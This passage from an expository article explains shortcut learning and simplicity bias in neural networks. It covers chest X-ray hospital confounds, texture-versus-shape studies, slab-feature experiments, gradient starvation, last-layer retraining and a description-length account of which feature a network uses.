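# Simplicity bias in neural networks: shortcut learning and spurious features

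## What shortcut learning is

Shortcut learning occurs when a neural network reaches the right answers by using a cue that its designers did not intend, and goes wrong when that cue is missing or misleading. A well-known case is a pneumonia classifier described in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, then tested it on new X-rays from those two systems and from a third, in Indiana. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.931 on new scans from the first two systems and 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

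Part of the explanation is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH scans. Ranking the pooled scans by hospital alone therefore predicts pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. The hospital is also easy to recognize from the image. A second network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify it was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH scans. Heatmaps showed that this network had picked up, among other things, a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right.

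Retellings often merge the two networks. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular article from 2020, says that the pneumonia classifier itself looks only at the type of token, which the original study does not claim. The token was not necessary for identifying the hospital either, since on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH scan were each enough to do so with at least 95% confidence. There is better evidence that the pneumonia network relied on the hospital. Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on scans from the two training hospitals and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals but was only 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana scans include just 39 cases of pneumonia,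 so those figures are rough, but the pattern is hard to explain any other way. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, from June 2026, still lists poor transfer between hospitals as a common weakness of such models.

### Training, features and tests

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The pneumonia network had about seven million. Training runs labelled examples through the network and computes a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels. Gradient descent then finds, for each parameter, which small change would lower the loss, makes all those changes, and repeats. The designers may want the network to learn a particular rule, but that rule affects the parameters only through the examples, the loss and the network's design.

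A feature is any property of the input that a network can use to predict the answer. The core feature is the one the network's designers intend it to use, in this case the signs of disease in the lungs. A spurious feature, such as the look of a Mount Sinai scan, is correlated with the right answer in the training data but not reliably outside it. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, so it does well on data like the training data and fails when conditions change.

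Researchers usually test a network by measuring its accuracy on a random part of the data held back from training. This test exposes memorization but cannot expose a shortcut, because a random split leaves the same spurious features in both parts. Exposing a shortcut requires a distribution shift, which is a systematic difference between the training data and the data the network is later given. The shifted data are called out-of-distribution, and the Indiana scans are an example.

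Researchers have not settled on one formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three in current use: a feature that works on ordinary test data but fails when the data distribution shifts, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes to the input can break. The first is the most practical, since applying it requires only a second test set, and it comes from the paper that established how the subject is now studied.

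### Four sets of decision rules

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify the objects by location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the objects appeared in other positions.

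Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four sets, each contained in the one before. The first holds every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel, which every picture does. The second holds the rules that classify the training pictures correctly. Some of these only memorize those pictures and fail on new ones, so the third set holds the rules that also pass an ordinary test. For stars and moons, it includes at least three rules, which classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The fourth set is the intended solution, shape, which still works when the objects move or change size. Shortcuts are the rules in the third set that are not in the fourth.

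In the training pictures, shape and location fit every label equally well. A person who picks shape is relying on a lifetime of dealing with objects. The Gradient article concludes that there is no reason to expect the network to favour one over the other. That is true of the data alone, but Geirhos and colleagues also hold that networks always learn the easiest solution available, so something other than the labels must determine which solution is easiest. Their own example supports this. The network in the experiment was fully connected, with a separate parameter for every pixel position. A convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole picture, could not, by design, have used the location shortcut.

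### Where shortcuts come from

Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two causes, the first of which is that the data make them possible. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a network can score well on photographs of cows by detecting grass. It then fails to recognize a cow on a beach, and a similar network may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. The correlation is real and not a mistake in data collection, so more photographs of the same world would mostly repeat it. Geirhos and colleagues therefore doubt that a larger dataset alone would solve the problem.

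Shortcuts also arise from the way a classifier learns. It is trained to separate categories, so it can use any feature that does this, without learning what a cow is or how a cow's parts fit together. Once one cue is enough, the loss does little to make the network learn a second. In extreme cases, the network's decision depends on a single predictive pixel and nothing else in the image. Geirhos and colleagues point to a parallel in animal learning called blocking: an animal that already associates a light with food sometimes fails to learn that a new, equally reliable signal also predicts food.

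Which cue a network learns first depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions that make some solutions easier to learn than others. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to the architecture, training data, loss function and optimizer. For example, convolution, an architectural choice, affects how easily a network can use location. Altering the training data can close off a particular shortcut. Cross-entropy, the most common loss for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard optimizer, uses a small random batch of examples at each step and tends to find simple functions. Large steps favour simple patterns common to many examples, while small steps make it easier to fit complex ones. How the four sources interact was poorly understood in 2020.

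A good test score can therefore reflect a shortcut rather than the ability the test was meant to measure. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences of colour, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were actually smelling the paint. (The source is a colleague's recollection, not a published experiment.) Comparative psychologists guard against such errors with Morgan's Canon, the rule that one should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process where a lower one will do. Geirhos and colleagues propose that, likewise, one should not credit a network with a high-level ability, such as understanding a scene, where a shortcut would explain the result. This puts the burden of proof on the person who claims that the network has the ability. Geirhos and colleagues say explicitly that it does not show that networks lack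 such abilities.

### Texture or shape

An important but now contested piece of evidence for shortcut learning in object recognition is that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) favour texture over shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested CNNs trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used neural networks to edit an image of a cat so that it had an elephant's skin. A standard CNN, ResNet-50, labelled the result an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. People mostly classified such images by shape. The same architecture learned to use shape when trained on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, so convolution alone did not explain the bias. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith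 (2019) distinguished what a network represents from what drives its decision, and found that architectures with better ImageNet scores generally showed less texture bias.

Mixed images of this kind show which cue a network follows when cues conflict, but not how much it needs each cue on a normal photograph. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) therefore re-tested the claim by suppressing one cue at a time. They also criticised the original images, in which the borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, and the original human experiment, in which people answered by clicking on silhouettes. Their test used 800 photographs in 16 categories and twenty human participants. They cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to damage overall shape, and used a 6-by-6 grid to damage local shape, such as the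 outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that spares edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table gives the percentage of its original accuracy that each viewer kept.

| Viewer | Overall shape damaged | Local shape damaged | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
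| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The old ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy without texture but lost nearly three quarters of it without local shape. Better training, with almost no change in architecture, more than doubled the accuracy it kept without local shape. The basic vision transformer, which relates all parts of an image to one another instead of sliding small filters over it, performed much like the ResNet-50 with modern training. CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions, came closest to the human results. The features that networks relied on also varied with subject matter. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for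 aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

Two papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about how much networks rely on texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found many of the original mixed images hard even for people to read, and built cleaner ones. On these, texture made up 0.49 of ResNet-50's preference, almost an even balance, compared with 0.77 on the original images. Two families of large recent models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, favoured shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that in the re-test by Burgert and colleagues, shuffling may destroy more information than smoothing does. They measured how much each alteration blurs the boundaries between categories and compared alterations that blur them by similar amounts.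 In this comparison, all five of their CNNs depended more on texture.

This objection is fair, but it does not restore the old result. Jiang and colleagues removed texture with ordinary blur, which also damaged shape when Burgert and colleagues tested it. By their measure, such blur left 66% of shape intact, compared with 80% for the edge-sparing filter. Equalizing the total damage does not show how much of it fell on texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) again reports that standard networks follow texture on images whose shape and texture conflict, and that they shift markedly towards shape when language guides the training. The dispute is still open, but whichever side is right, older CNNs rely heavily on fine local detail, whatever we call it, and the extent of that reliance varies a good deal with training.

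### The case for simplicity

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules before, or instead of, complex ones. Researchers first valued it as a possible explanation for why large networks do well on new data. Classical statistics predicts that they will fail, because a model with far more parameters than training examples will fit the noise in its data.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, give the most developed recent version, using a problem small enough that the possible labelings can be counted. A network takes seven binary digits as input and outputs 0 or 1. They train it on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. That leaves $2^{64}$, or about 20 billion billion, ways to label the rest, all consistent with the training data. A learner that picked among these at random would do no better than chance on the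 remaining inputs.

Neural networks are biased toward simple functions even before training. Mingard and colleagues set a network's parameters randomly a hundred million times and recorded which function each setting produced. A given simple function, meaning one whose table of outputs compresses well, appeared far more often than a given complex one. The probability of a function $f$ fell roughly as $2^{-K(f)}$, where $K(f)$ is its complexity in bits. The number of functions of complexity $K$ grows as $2^{K}$, so the two effects cancel, and the network is about as likely to produce a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. Without the bias, almost all the functions produced would be complex, because there are far more complex functions than simple ones.

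Earlier work had made a similar argument but could not vary the bias to see whether it mattered. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in one type of network by widening the spread of its random starting parameters. The trained network still fitted its 64 examples perfectly, but when the target was simple it did much worse on the other 64 than with the stronger bias. On very complex targets, both versions did badly. Experiments on two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, showed the same pattern, though the networks used there are too large for the full calculation. The bias therefore helps because the data people care about tend to have simple structure, and it would give no advantage averaged over all possible targets.

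In the terms of Geirhos and colleagues, simplicity bias explains how a network gets from rules that merely fit the training data to rules that also pass an ordinary test, where the unseen inputs come from the same pool as the training inputs. The star-and-moon network can pass such a test by using location, which works on every picture with the familiar layout. Simplicity bias does not help with the last step, from those rules to the intended one, and when the spurious feature is simpler than the intended one, it pushes the network toward the spurious feature.

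How much to trust a simple rule may therefore depend on the problem. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* accepts Occam's razor as a general policy. But it argues that a problem that took evolution millions of years to solve, and that engineers have failed to solve for decades, is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so a network that finds one has probably found a shortcut. Mingard and colleagues similarly note that too strong a simplicity bias would keep a network from learning complex functions, citing experiments that Harshay Shah and colleagues published in 2020 as *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. In their own networks, Mingard and colleagues could weaken the bias but not strengthen it much.

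## Why training can settle on the simplest feature

It is hard to check whether a network prefers the simpler of two features in ordinary photographs, because nobody can say exactly how simple grass or a cow's outline is. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah et al. (2020) avoided this problem by building datasets in which they knew exactly how simple each feature was.

In most of these datasets, each example is a list of 50 numbers with a positive or negative label, and each number is one feature. A linear feature is at least 0.1 in every positive example and at most −0.1 in every negative one, so a single cut at zero separates the classes. A slab feature also separates them perfectly, but the classes alternate along the number line. A 5-slab feature has five bands and needs four cuts, and a 7-slab feature needs six. A feature's simplicity is measured by the fewest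 cuts, or linear pieces of the decision boundary, needed to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. The researchers also rotated the data at random, so that no single input to the network matched a single feature.

To find out which features a trained network relied on, researchers shuffled the values of one feature across the examples and left everything else, including the labels, unchanged. The shuffled feature keeps the same range of values but no longer predicts the label. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network depended on that feature. If neither the accuracy nor the network's raw scores change, the network did not use it.

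When given one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, each sufficient for 100% accuracy, the networks used only the linear one. Shuffling it reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 slab features at once had no effect. The result was the same with 249 complex features, and for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. Without the linear feature, the same networks reached 100% accuracy on the slab features, so a lack of capacity or data does not explain the result. The preferred feature also did not have to be linear. When given one 5-slab feature among 7-slab features, the networks used the 5-slab one.

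A more realistic dataset placed a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks classified these pairs by the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

### A head start for the linear feature

Harshay Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result (their Theorem 1) for a simplified dataset with $d$ coordinates. The first, linear coordinate equals the label, +1 or −1. The second is a 3-slab feature, which is 0 in negative examples and randomly −1 or +1 in positive ones. The rest are noise. The network has one hidden layer with small random initial weights. It trains for a few large-batch steps on the hinge loss, which drops to zero once an example is classified correctly by a fixed margin. With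 high probability, the trained network makes almost no errors on new data, and its weights on the linear coordinate are larger than those on the slab coordinate by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithms, or about 100 when $d$ is 10,000. The slab weights barely move from their initial values.

The square root comes from a cancellation. Every example pushes a hidden unit's weight on the linear coordinate in the same direction. On the slab coordinate, positive examples at +1 and −1 push the weight in opposite directions, and these pushes would cancel exactly if the unit were active equally often on both sides. The unit is active slightly more often on one side, but the difference is only of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ because the many noise coordinates mostly determine when it is active.

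### Gradient starvation

Theorem 1 covers only the first few steps, so the slab weights might still catch up later. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a reason why they often do not. Gradient starvation is the loss of training signal for other features once one feature already classifies the examples correctly. It follows from the shape of the usual loss. Let the margin $m$ of an example be its label, +1 or −1, times the network's output, so that $m$ is positive when the answer is right and grows with confidence. For two classes, cross-entropy is then the logistic loss, and the steepness of its slope is the weight that the example has in the gradient:

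$$\ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m}),\qquad \left|\frac{d\ell}{dm}\right|=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

Take a model with output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, in which both features match the label perfectly but the first is faster to learn. Both $w_1$ and $w_2$ start at zero, so every example has margin 0 and weight 0.5. As $w_1$ grows, it raises all the margins, and an example's weight falls to 0.12 at $m=2$ and to about 0.007 at $m=5$. By then the gradient for $w_2$ has shrunk about 75-fold, although the second feature is still just as predictive, and training may well end before $w_2$ has grown much.

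Counterexamples to the first feature leave a stronger push on $w_2$ once $w_1$ has grown. Suppose the first feature matches the label in only 950 of 1,000 examples, both features take the values +1 and −1, and $w_2$ is still near zero. Then $w_1$ stops growing at about 2.9, where each of the 950 examples has a weight of 0.05 and each of the 50 counterexamples has a weight of 0.95, so the two groups pull $w_1$ equally hard in opposite directions. Both groups still push $w_2$ up, with a combined weight of 95, compared with 500 at the start. With only 10 counterexamples the combined weight is about 20, and with none it falls towards zero.

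*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that the head start and the starvation work together when both layers of a two-layer network train on the logistic loss. The core feature is whether two binary digits differ, and the spurious feature is a third digit that nearly always agrees with the label. The spurious feature grows first, and exponentially fast. Its large margins then suppress the core feature, even when there is enough data to learn the core feature on its own. The trained network almost always predicts the label that the third digit indicates, so it misclassifies almost all counterexamples, where that digit and the label disagree. The proof requires the share of counterexamples to shrink towards zero as the number of digits grows. In simulations with a larger, fixed share, some hidden units learned the core feature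 later in training, while others kept the spurious one.

Pezeshki and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks that behave almost like linear models during training, when two features overlap in the examples, strengthening the stronger one lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. They illustrate this with a chess book that marks each best move with a red arrow. Learning to follow the arrows is harmless in itself, but once a network has learned this, training no longer pushes it to learn chess.

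Their remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on large outputs, which keeps margins small and so preserves each example's weight. They tested it on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Accuracy on the worst-classified group rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The version used on CelebA had four settings to tune. In another test, on coloured digits, the network still learned the misleading colour but also learned the digits' shapes.

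### Three harms and two failed remedies

If the simplest feature is spurious, a distribution shift can lower a network's accuracy to chance, even though other features still give the right answer. The drop can't be detected from the network's confidence, because its scores stay the same when every complex feature contradicts the simple one. Harshay Shah and colleagues propose that this reliance on the simplest feature explains failures under distribution shift in general. Their explanation depends on the hypothesis that real spurious features are simple, which their experiments do not test.

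The second harm is vulnerability to adversarial changes, small alterations chosen to make a network fail. A classifier that averaged over all $d$ features would withstand changes of size up to about $\sqrt{d}$, since an attacker would have to alter many features at once, but one that relies on a single feature fails after a change of fixed size, however large $d$ is. For a network trained on the joined images, the researchers computed a single alteration that worked across inputs, and 99.3% of it fell on the digit.

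Simplicity bias can also lower accuracy on ordinary test data. In one experiment, researchers combined a noisy linear feature, which could give at most 95% accuracy, with 49 seven-slab features that were each 100% predictive. They trained networks of six sizes and tried 180 combinations of training settings for each size. Test accuracy stayed between 94.0% and 94.9%, and shuffling the noisy feature reduced accuracy to chance. Gradient starvation cannot fully explain this, because the examples that the noisy feature gets wrong keep a large weight in the gradient. Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the networks evidently memorized most of those examples without learning a slab feature that would have classified all of them. The complexity of the slab features must itself have been an obstacle.

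Two standard techniques did not help. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained networks, which works best when they make different mistakes. In a noisier version of the same data, every network relied on the same linear feature and made the same mistakes, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75% accuracy. Ensembles did help when all the features were equally simple, because different random starts led to different features. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, made networks more robust, but they did this by combining several simple features and still ignored the complex ones. When the researchers trained for more robustness than the simple features could provide, accuracy fell to chance.

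### How far the result extends

Harshay Shah and colleagues call this simplicity bias "extreme", which is a fair description of what they found in their data. Whether it applies more widely was the main dispute in the NeurIPS reviews of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). One reviewer objected that one can always construct a dataset on which an algorithm that favours simplicity will fail, and that only the joined images had some claim to realism. This reviewer raised the paper's score by a point after Shah and colleagues defended the realism of their datasets and agreed to say that the results apply to specific, constructed ones. Another reviewer lowered the score by a point because they had not adequately addressed the charge of overclaiming, but still wanted the paper published if they did so.

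The objection is right that such data cannot show how common the problem is. But the design of the data did not force the networks to rely on one feature. They could also have used a few of the other 249, which would have made them more robust.

A third reviewer asked what would happen if a network already used a complex feature at the start of training. The published appendix describes an experiment that tests this. The researchers first trained a network on slab features alone, then replaced a slab feature it was not using with a linear feature and continued training. The network came to rely partly on the linear feature. When they started from a blend of the trained network and a random one, with the trained network making up half or less, the resulting network relied only on the linear feature.

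Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, tested for this bias using real photographs. They used a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet to turn each photograph into 2,048 numbers, then trained a small network on those numbers. On a two-class image set, the small network was 93.1% accurate, and its answers depended almost entirely on one direction in the 2,048-dimensional space. Replacing everything except that direction with values from a different image lowered accuracy only to 89.9%, while replacing that direction alone lowered it to 49.5%. A second network trained without that direction also did well, so the first had left useful information unused. This is good evidence that networks can rely on narrow information outside constructed data, but weaker evidence that they rely on a simple cue, because one direction in the output of a large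 pretrained network can combine many visible properties.

In the same study, Morwani and colleagues made ensembles more diverse by removing the directions that the first network used and training the second on what remained. On the two-class set, two independently trained networks shared about 96% of their mistakes, measured against the more accurate of the two, while the pair trained this way shared about 79%.

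### Features that a network learns but does not use

Shuffling a feature shows whether a network uses it, but not whether the network has learned it. In a typical classifier, the earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers, and the last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of them. These numbers may encode a core feature that has little effect on the answer because the last layer gives it too little weight.

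In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson looked for such features in joined images like those of Harshay Shah and colleagues, treating the digit on top as spurious and the lower image as the core feature. To see what a trained network had learned, they kept its earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on balanced examples, in which the digit no longer indicated the answer.

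When the digit matched the label in every training image, the original networks scored 0% on the worst group of mismatched images, in agreement with the earlier result. The new last layer could still recover the core feature with high accuracy when the lower image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but it was less accurate for cars and trucks. When the digit matched in 99% or 95% of the training images, the new last layer recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained on the lower image alone, even for cars and trucks. This is consistent with the logistic loss, where a few counterexamples preserve the training signal for the core feature.

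Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar result with Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They trained a network on a version in which the background always matched the type of bird. Its accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, this accuracy rose to 94%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced backgrounds. The network had learned to recognize the birds, but a mismatched background often led it to the wrong answer. Pretraining on ImageNet may have helped it learn to recognize them, though the networks trained on the joined images had no pretraining.

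This led to a repair that takes little compute. After training a network normally, researchers retrain only its last layer on a small balanced set. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after retraining. MultiNLI and CivilComments are text datasets, and the average weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Dataset and task | Spurious feature | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
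|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA: blond or not | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments: toxic or not | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Retraining the last layer brings large gains, particularly on images, but someone must identify the spurious feature and label examples for it. The method was also less effective at reducing reliance on texture. On images whose shape and texture conflict, retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with altered textures raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Much of the preference for texture therefore lies in the earlier layers.

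Later work found that last-layer retraining helps mainly because the retraining data contains extra counterexamples to the spurious feature. Some earlier studies had found gains even when this data seemed as unbalanced as the original data, which suggested that retraining had some benefit of its own. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied the balance of both datasets while keeping their sizes fixed. Retraining clearly beat ordinary training only when the retraining data was better balanced than the original data. The benefit also depends on the network having already learned the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that this assumption still lacks a theoretical justification, and their own theorem describes a case in which the spurious feature suppresses the learning of the core one.

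Results outside the standard benchmarks are also less favourable. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that on medical images the method could improve the worst group's accuracy but left the networks susceptible to spurious correlations. One reason may be that image networks usually average their activations over all image positions before the last layer, which mixes the object with its background. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) replaces this average with a learned weighting of positions and improves on last-layer retraining on every dataset tested.

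## What decides which feature a network uses

In most of the slab experiments, every feature predicted the label perfectly, so only simplicity could determine which one the network used. Real features also differ in reliability. Grass is easier to detect than the outline of a cow, but it is a less reliable sign that a cow is present. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) therefore varied predictivity and availability separately. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

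### Predictivity and availability

The researchers' datasets contained a core feature and a potential shortcut. Each was a number whose sign usually matched the label, +1 or −1, and the core feature's sign matched it in 90% of examples. The researchers multiplied each number by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space and added the results to form the input. Multiplying the shortcut by a further constant increased its share of the variation in the input, which made it more available but no more predictive.

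The two features were correlated with each other, so even the best possible classifier would rely on the shortcut to some extent. Shortcut bias is the excess over that amount:

$$\text{shortcut bias}=\text{reliance}_{\text{model}}-\text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

To measure reliance, Hermann and colleagues gave a classifier 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two features and calculated how much more closely its answers followed the sign of the shortcut than that of the core feature. A bias above zero means the network relies on the shortcut more than the data justify.

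When the two features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured the more available feature even when it was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks on the same data, and larger in networks with nonlinear hidden units than in linear ones.

A theoretical analysis of very wide two-layer networks gives a rule for this trade-off. Let $a$ be a feature's scale and $\mu$ the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations, which grows with predictivity. A linear network has no bias towards the feature with the larger scale. A network with ReLU units, the most common nonlinear kind, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a $\mu$ of about 1.28 and one of 85% to about 1.04, so making the less predictive feature's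 scale 24% larger than the other's would be enough to make the network more sensitive to it. The rule gives the direction of the preference but not its size, which could be very small because the difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative. The experiments used much larger ratios of scale, such as 32 and 64.

In images, size alone can make a feature more available. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. The network relied more on the circle as the circle grew, and at a size ratio of four it did so even when the circle was less predictive than the square. Backgrounds fill most of a photograph, which may be one reason they are such common shortcuts. On the Waterbirds images, making the bird larger, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour all improved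 accuracy on birds shown in the wrong habitat.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found the same combination in established image datasets, where the shortcut features were less predictive than the core features but more available. They measured availability by how closely a feature matched the patterns that a network learns fastest. They also showed that linear networks can favour a shortcut when most of the training examples share it. The result for linear networks above concerns a feature's scale, not how many examples share it, so the two findings are compatible. The preference can persist under a penalty on large outputs, so gradient starvation is not the only cause of shortcut learning.

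### Feature choice as compression

The amount of training data also matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will switch from one feature to another as the dataset grows. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. Description length is the number of bits needed to state a model plus the bits needed to state the labels given that model. Some of the bits for the labels are unavoidable, because even the best prediction leaves some uncertainty. These are the same for every model, so the learner in effect minimizes

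$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to state the model $p$, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of excess bits per label compared with the best possible prediction.

Suppose the task is to classify birds from photographs taken in several places. A spurious model uses the background, and a robust model uses the bird. An environment-specific model also works out where each photograph was taken and uses the patterns that hold there.

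| Model | Bits for the model | Excess bits per label | Total at 1,000 examples | Total at 50,000 | Total at 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 200 | 0.30 | 500 | 15,200 | 150,200 |
| Robust | 2,000 | 0.10 | 2,100 | 7,000 | 52,000 |
| Environment-specific | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The robust model takes 1,800 more bits to describe than the spurious one but saves 0.20 bits per label, so it gives a shorter total description after 9,000 examples. The environment-specific model takes another 18,000 bits and saves a further 0.10 bits per label, so it gives the shortest total after 180,000. More data therefore favors the robust model over the shortcut at first, but later favors the more complex environment-specific model, which may fail in an environment the network has never seen. If two features both predict the labels perfectly, neither needs excess bits to encode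 them, and the simpler feature is favored however large the dataset is, which agrees with the slab experiments.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on the task of telling whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. The core feature was the digit's shape. Colour was also correlated with the label, but in opposite directions in two environments. In one version of the task, three quarters of the images came from the same environment, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time. In another, the environments were balanced, so colour was useless on its own, and 15% of the labels disagreed with the digit. A column of black and white pixels at the edge of each image identified the environment, and the column and colour together gave the label exactly. To use the column, a network had to memorize 100 arbitrary pixel patterns.

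The researchers first measured how hard each feature was to learn on its own. They shuffled all the other features, trained networks on larger and larger samples, and added up the excess loss on new examples until performance levelled off. A feature that takes few examples to learn has a low total. From these totals they calculated the dataset size at which networks should switch from one feature to another. They then trained new networks on the original, unshuffled images and shuffled one feature at a time to find where the switch actually happened.

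Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 and were close in absolute value. Networks switched to shape earlier when colour was less reliable, and switched away from shape later when there were more pixel patterns. The change was more gradual than the theory predicts, because networks near the switching point used a mixture of features. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers, because the measurements require training many networks from scratch. It is therefore unclear whether the prediction would be as accurate for a large network on natural images, where features overlap and nobody has a complete list of them.

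### What "simple" means

Harshay Shah and colleagues, Hermann and colleagues, and Marty and colleagues all explain shortcuts by saying that some features are easier than others, but they measure ease differently. Harshay Shah and colleagues count the linear pieces in a decision boundary, which doesn't require training a network. Hermann and colleagues use availability, which depends on how the input presents the feature. Shrinking the circle in an image makes its colour less available, although the rule connecting colour to label still has the same number of pieces. Marty and colleagues estimate description length, which also depends on the learner, because a network that has already learned something relevant needs fewer examples to learn the rest.

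These measures often agree, but a finding about one may not hold for another. For example, the pixel patterns at the edge of the digit images are easy to see, but a rule based on them is long because it has to list 100 patterns.

The claim that networks learn simple features first is circular if a simple feature is just one that a network learns quickly. This objection does not apply to counting linear pieces, but it is a serious one for description length, because Marty and colleagues explicitly equate a simple model with one that takes few examples to learn. To answer it, they would have to point to the order of their experiment. They measured the description length of each feature on its own and only then predicted which one a network would use when both were present, and at what dataset size. That prediction could have been wrong if, for example, the networks had kept using colour long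 after shape became the shorter description.

The reply makes the theory testable, but it does not explain why colour takes fewer examples to learn than shape. That depends on the architecture, the input and the optimizer.

### The choice of optimizer

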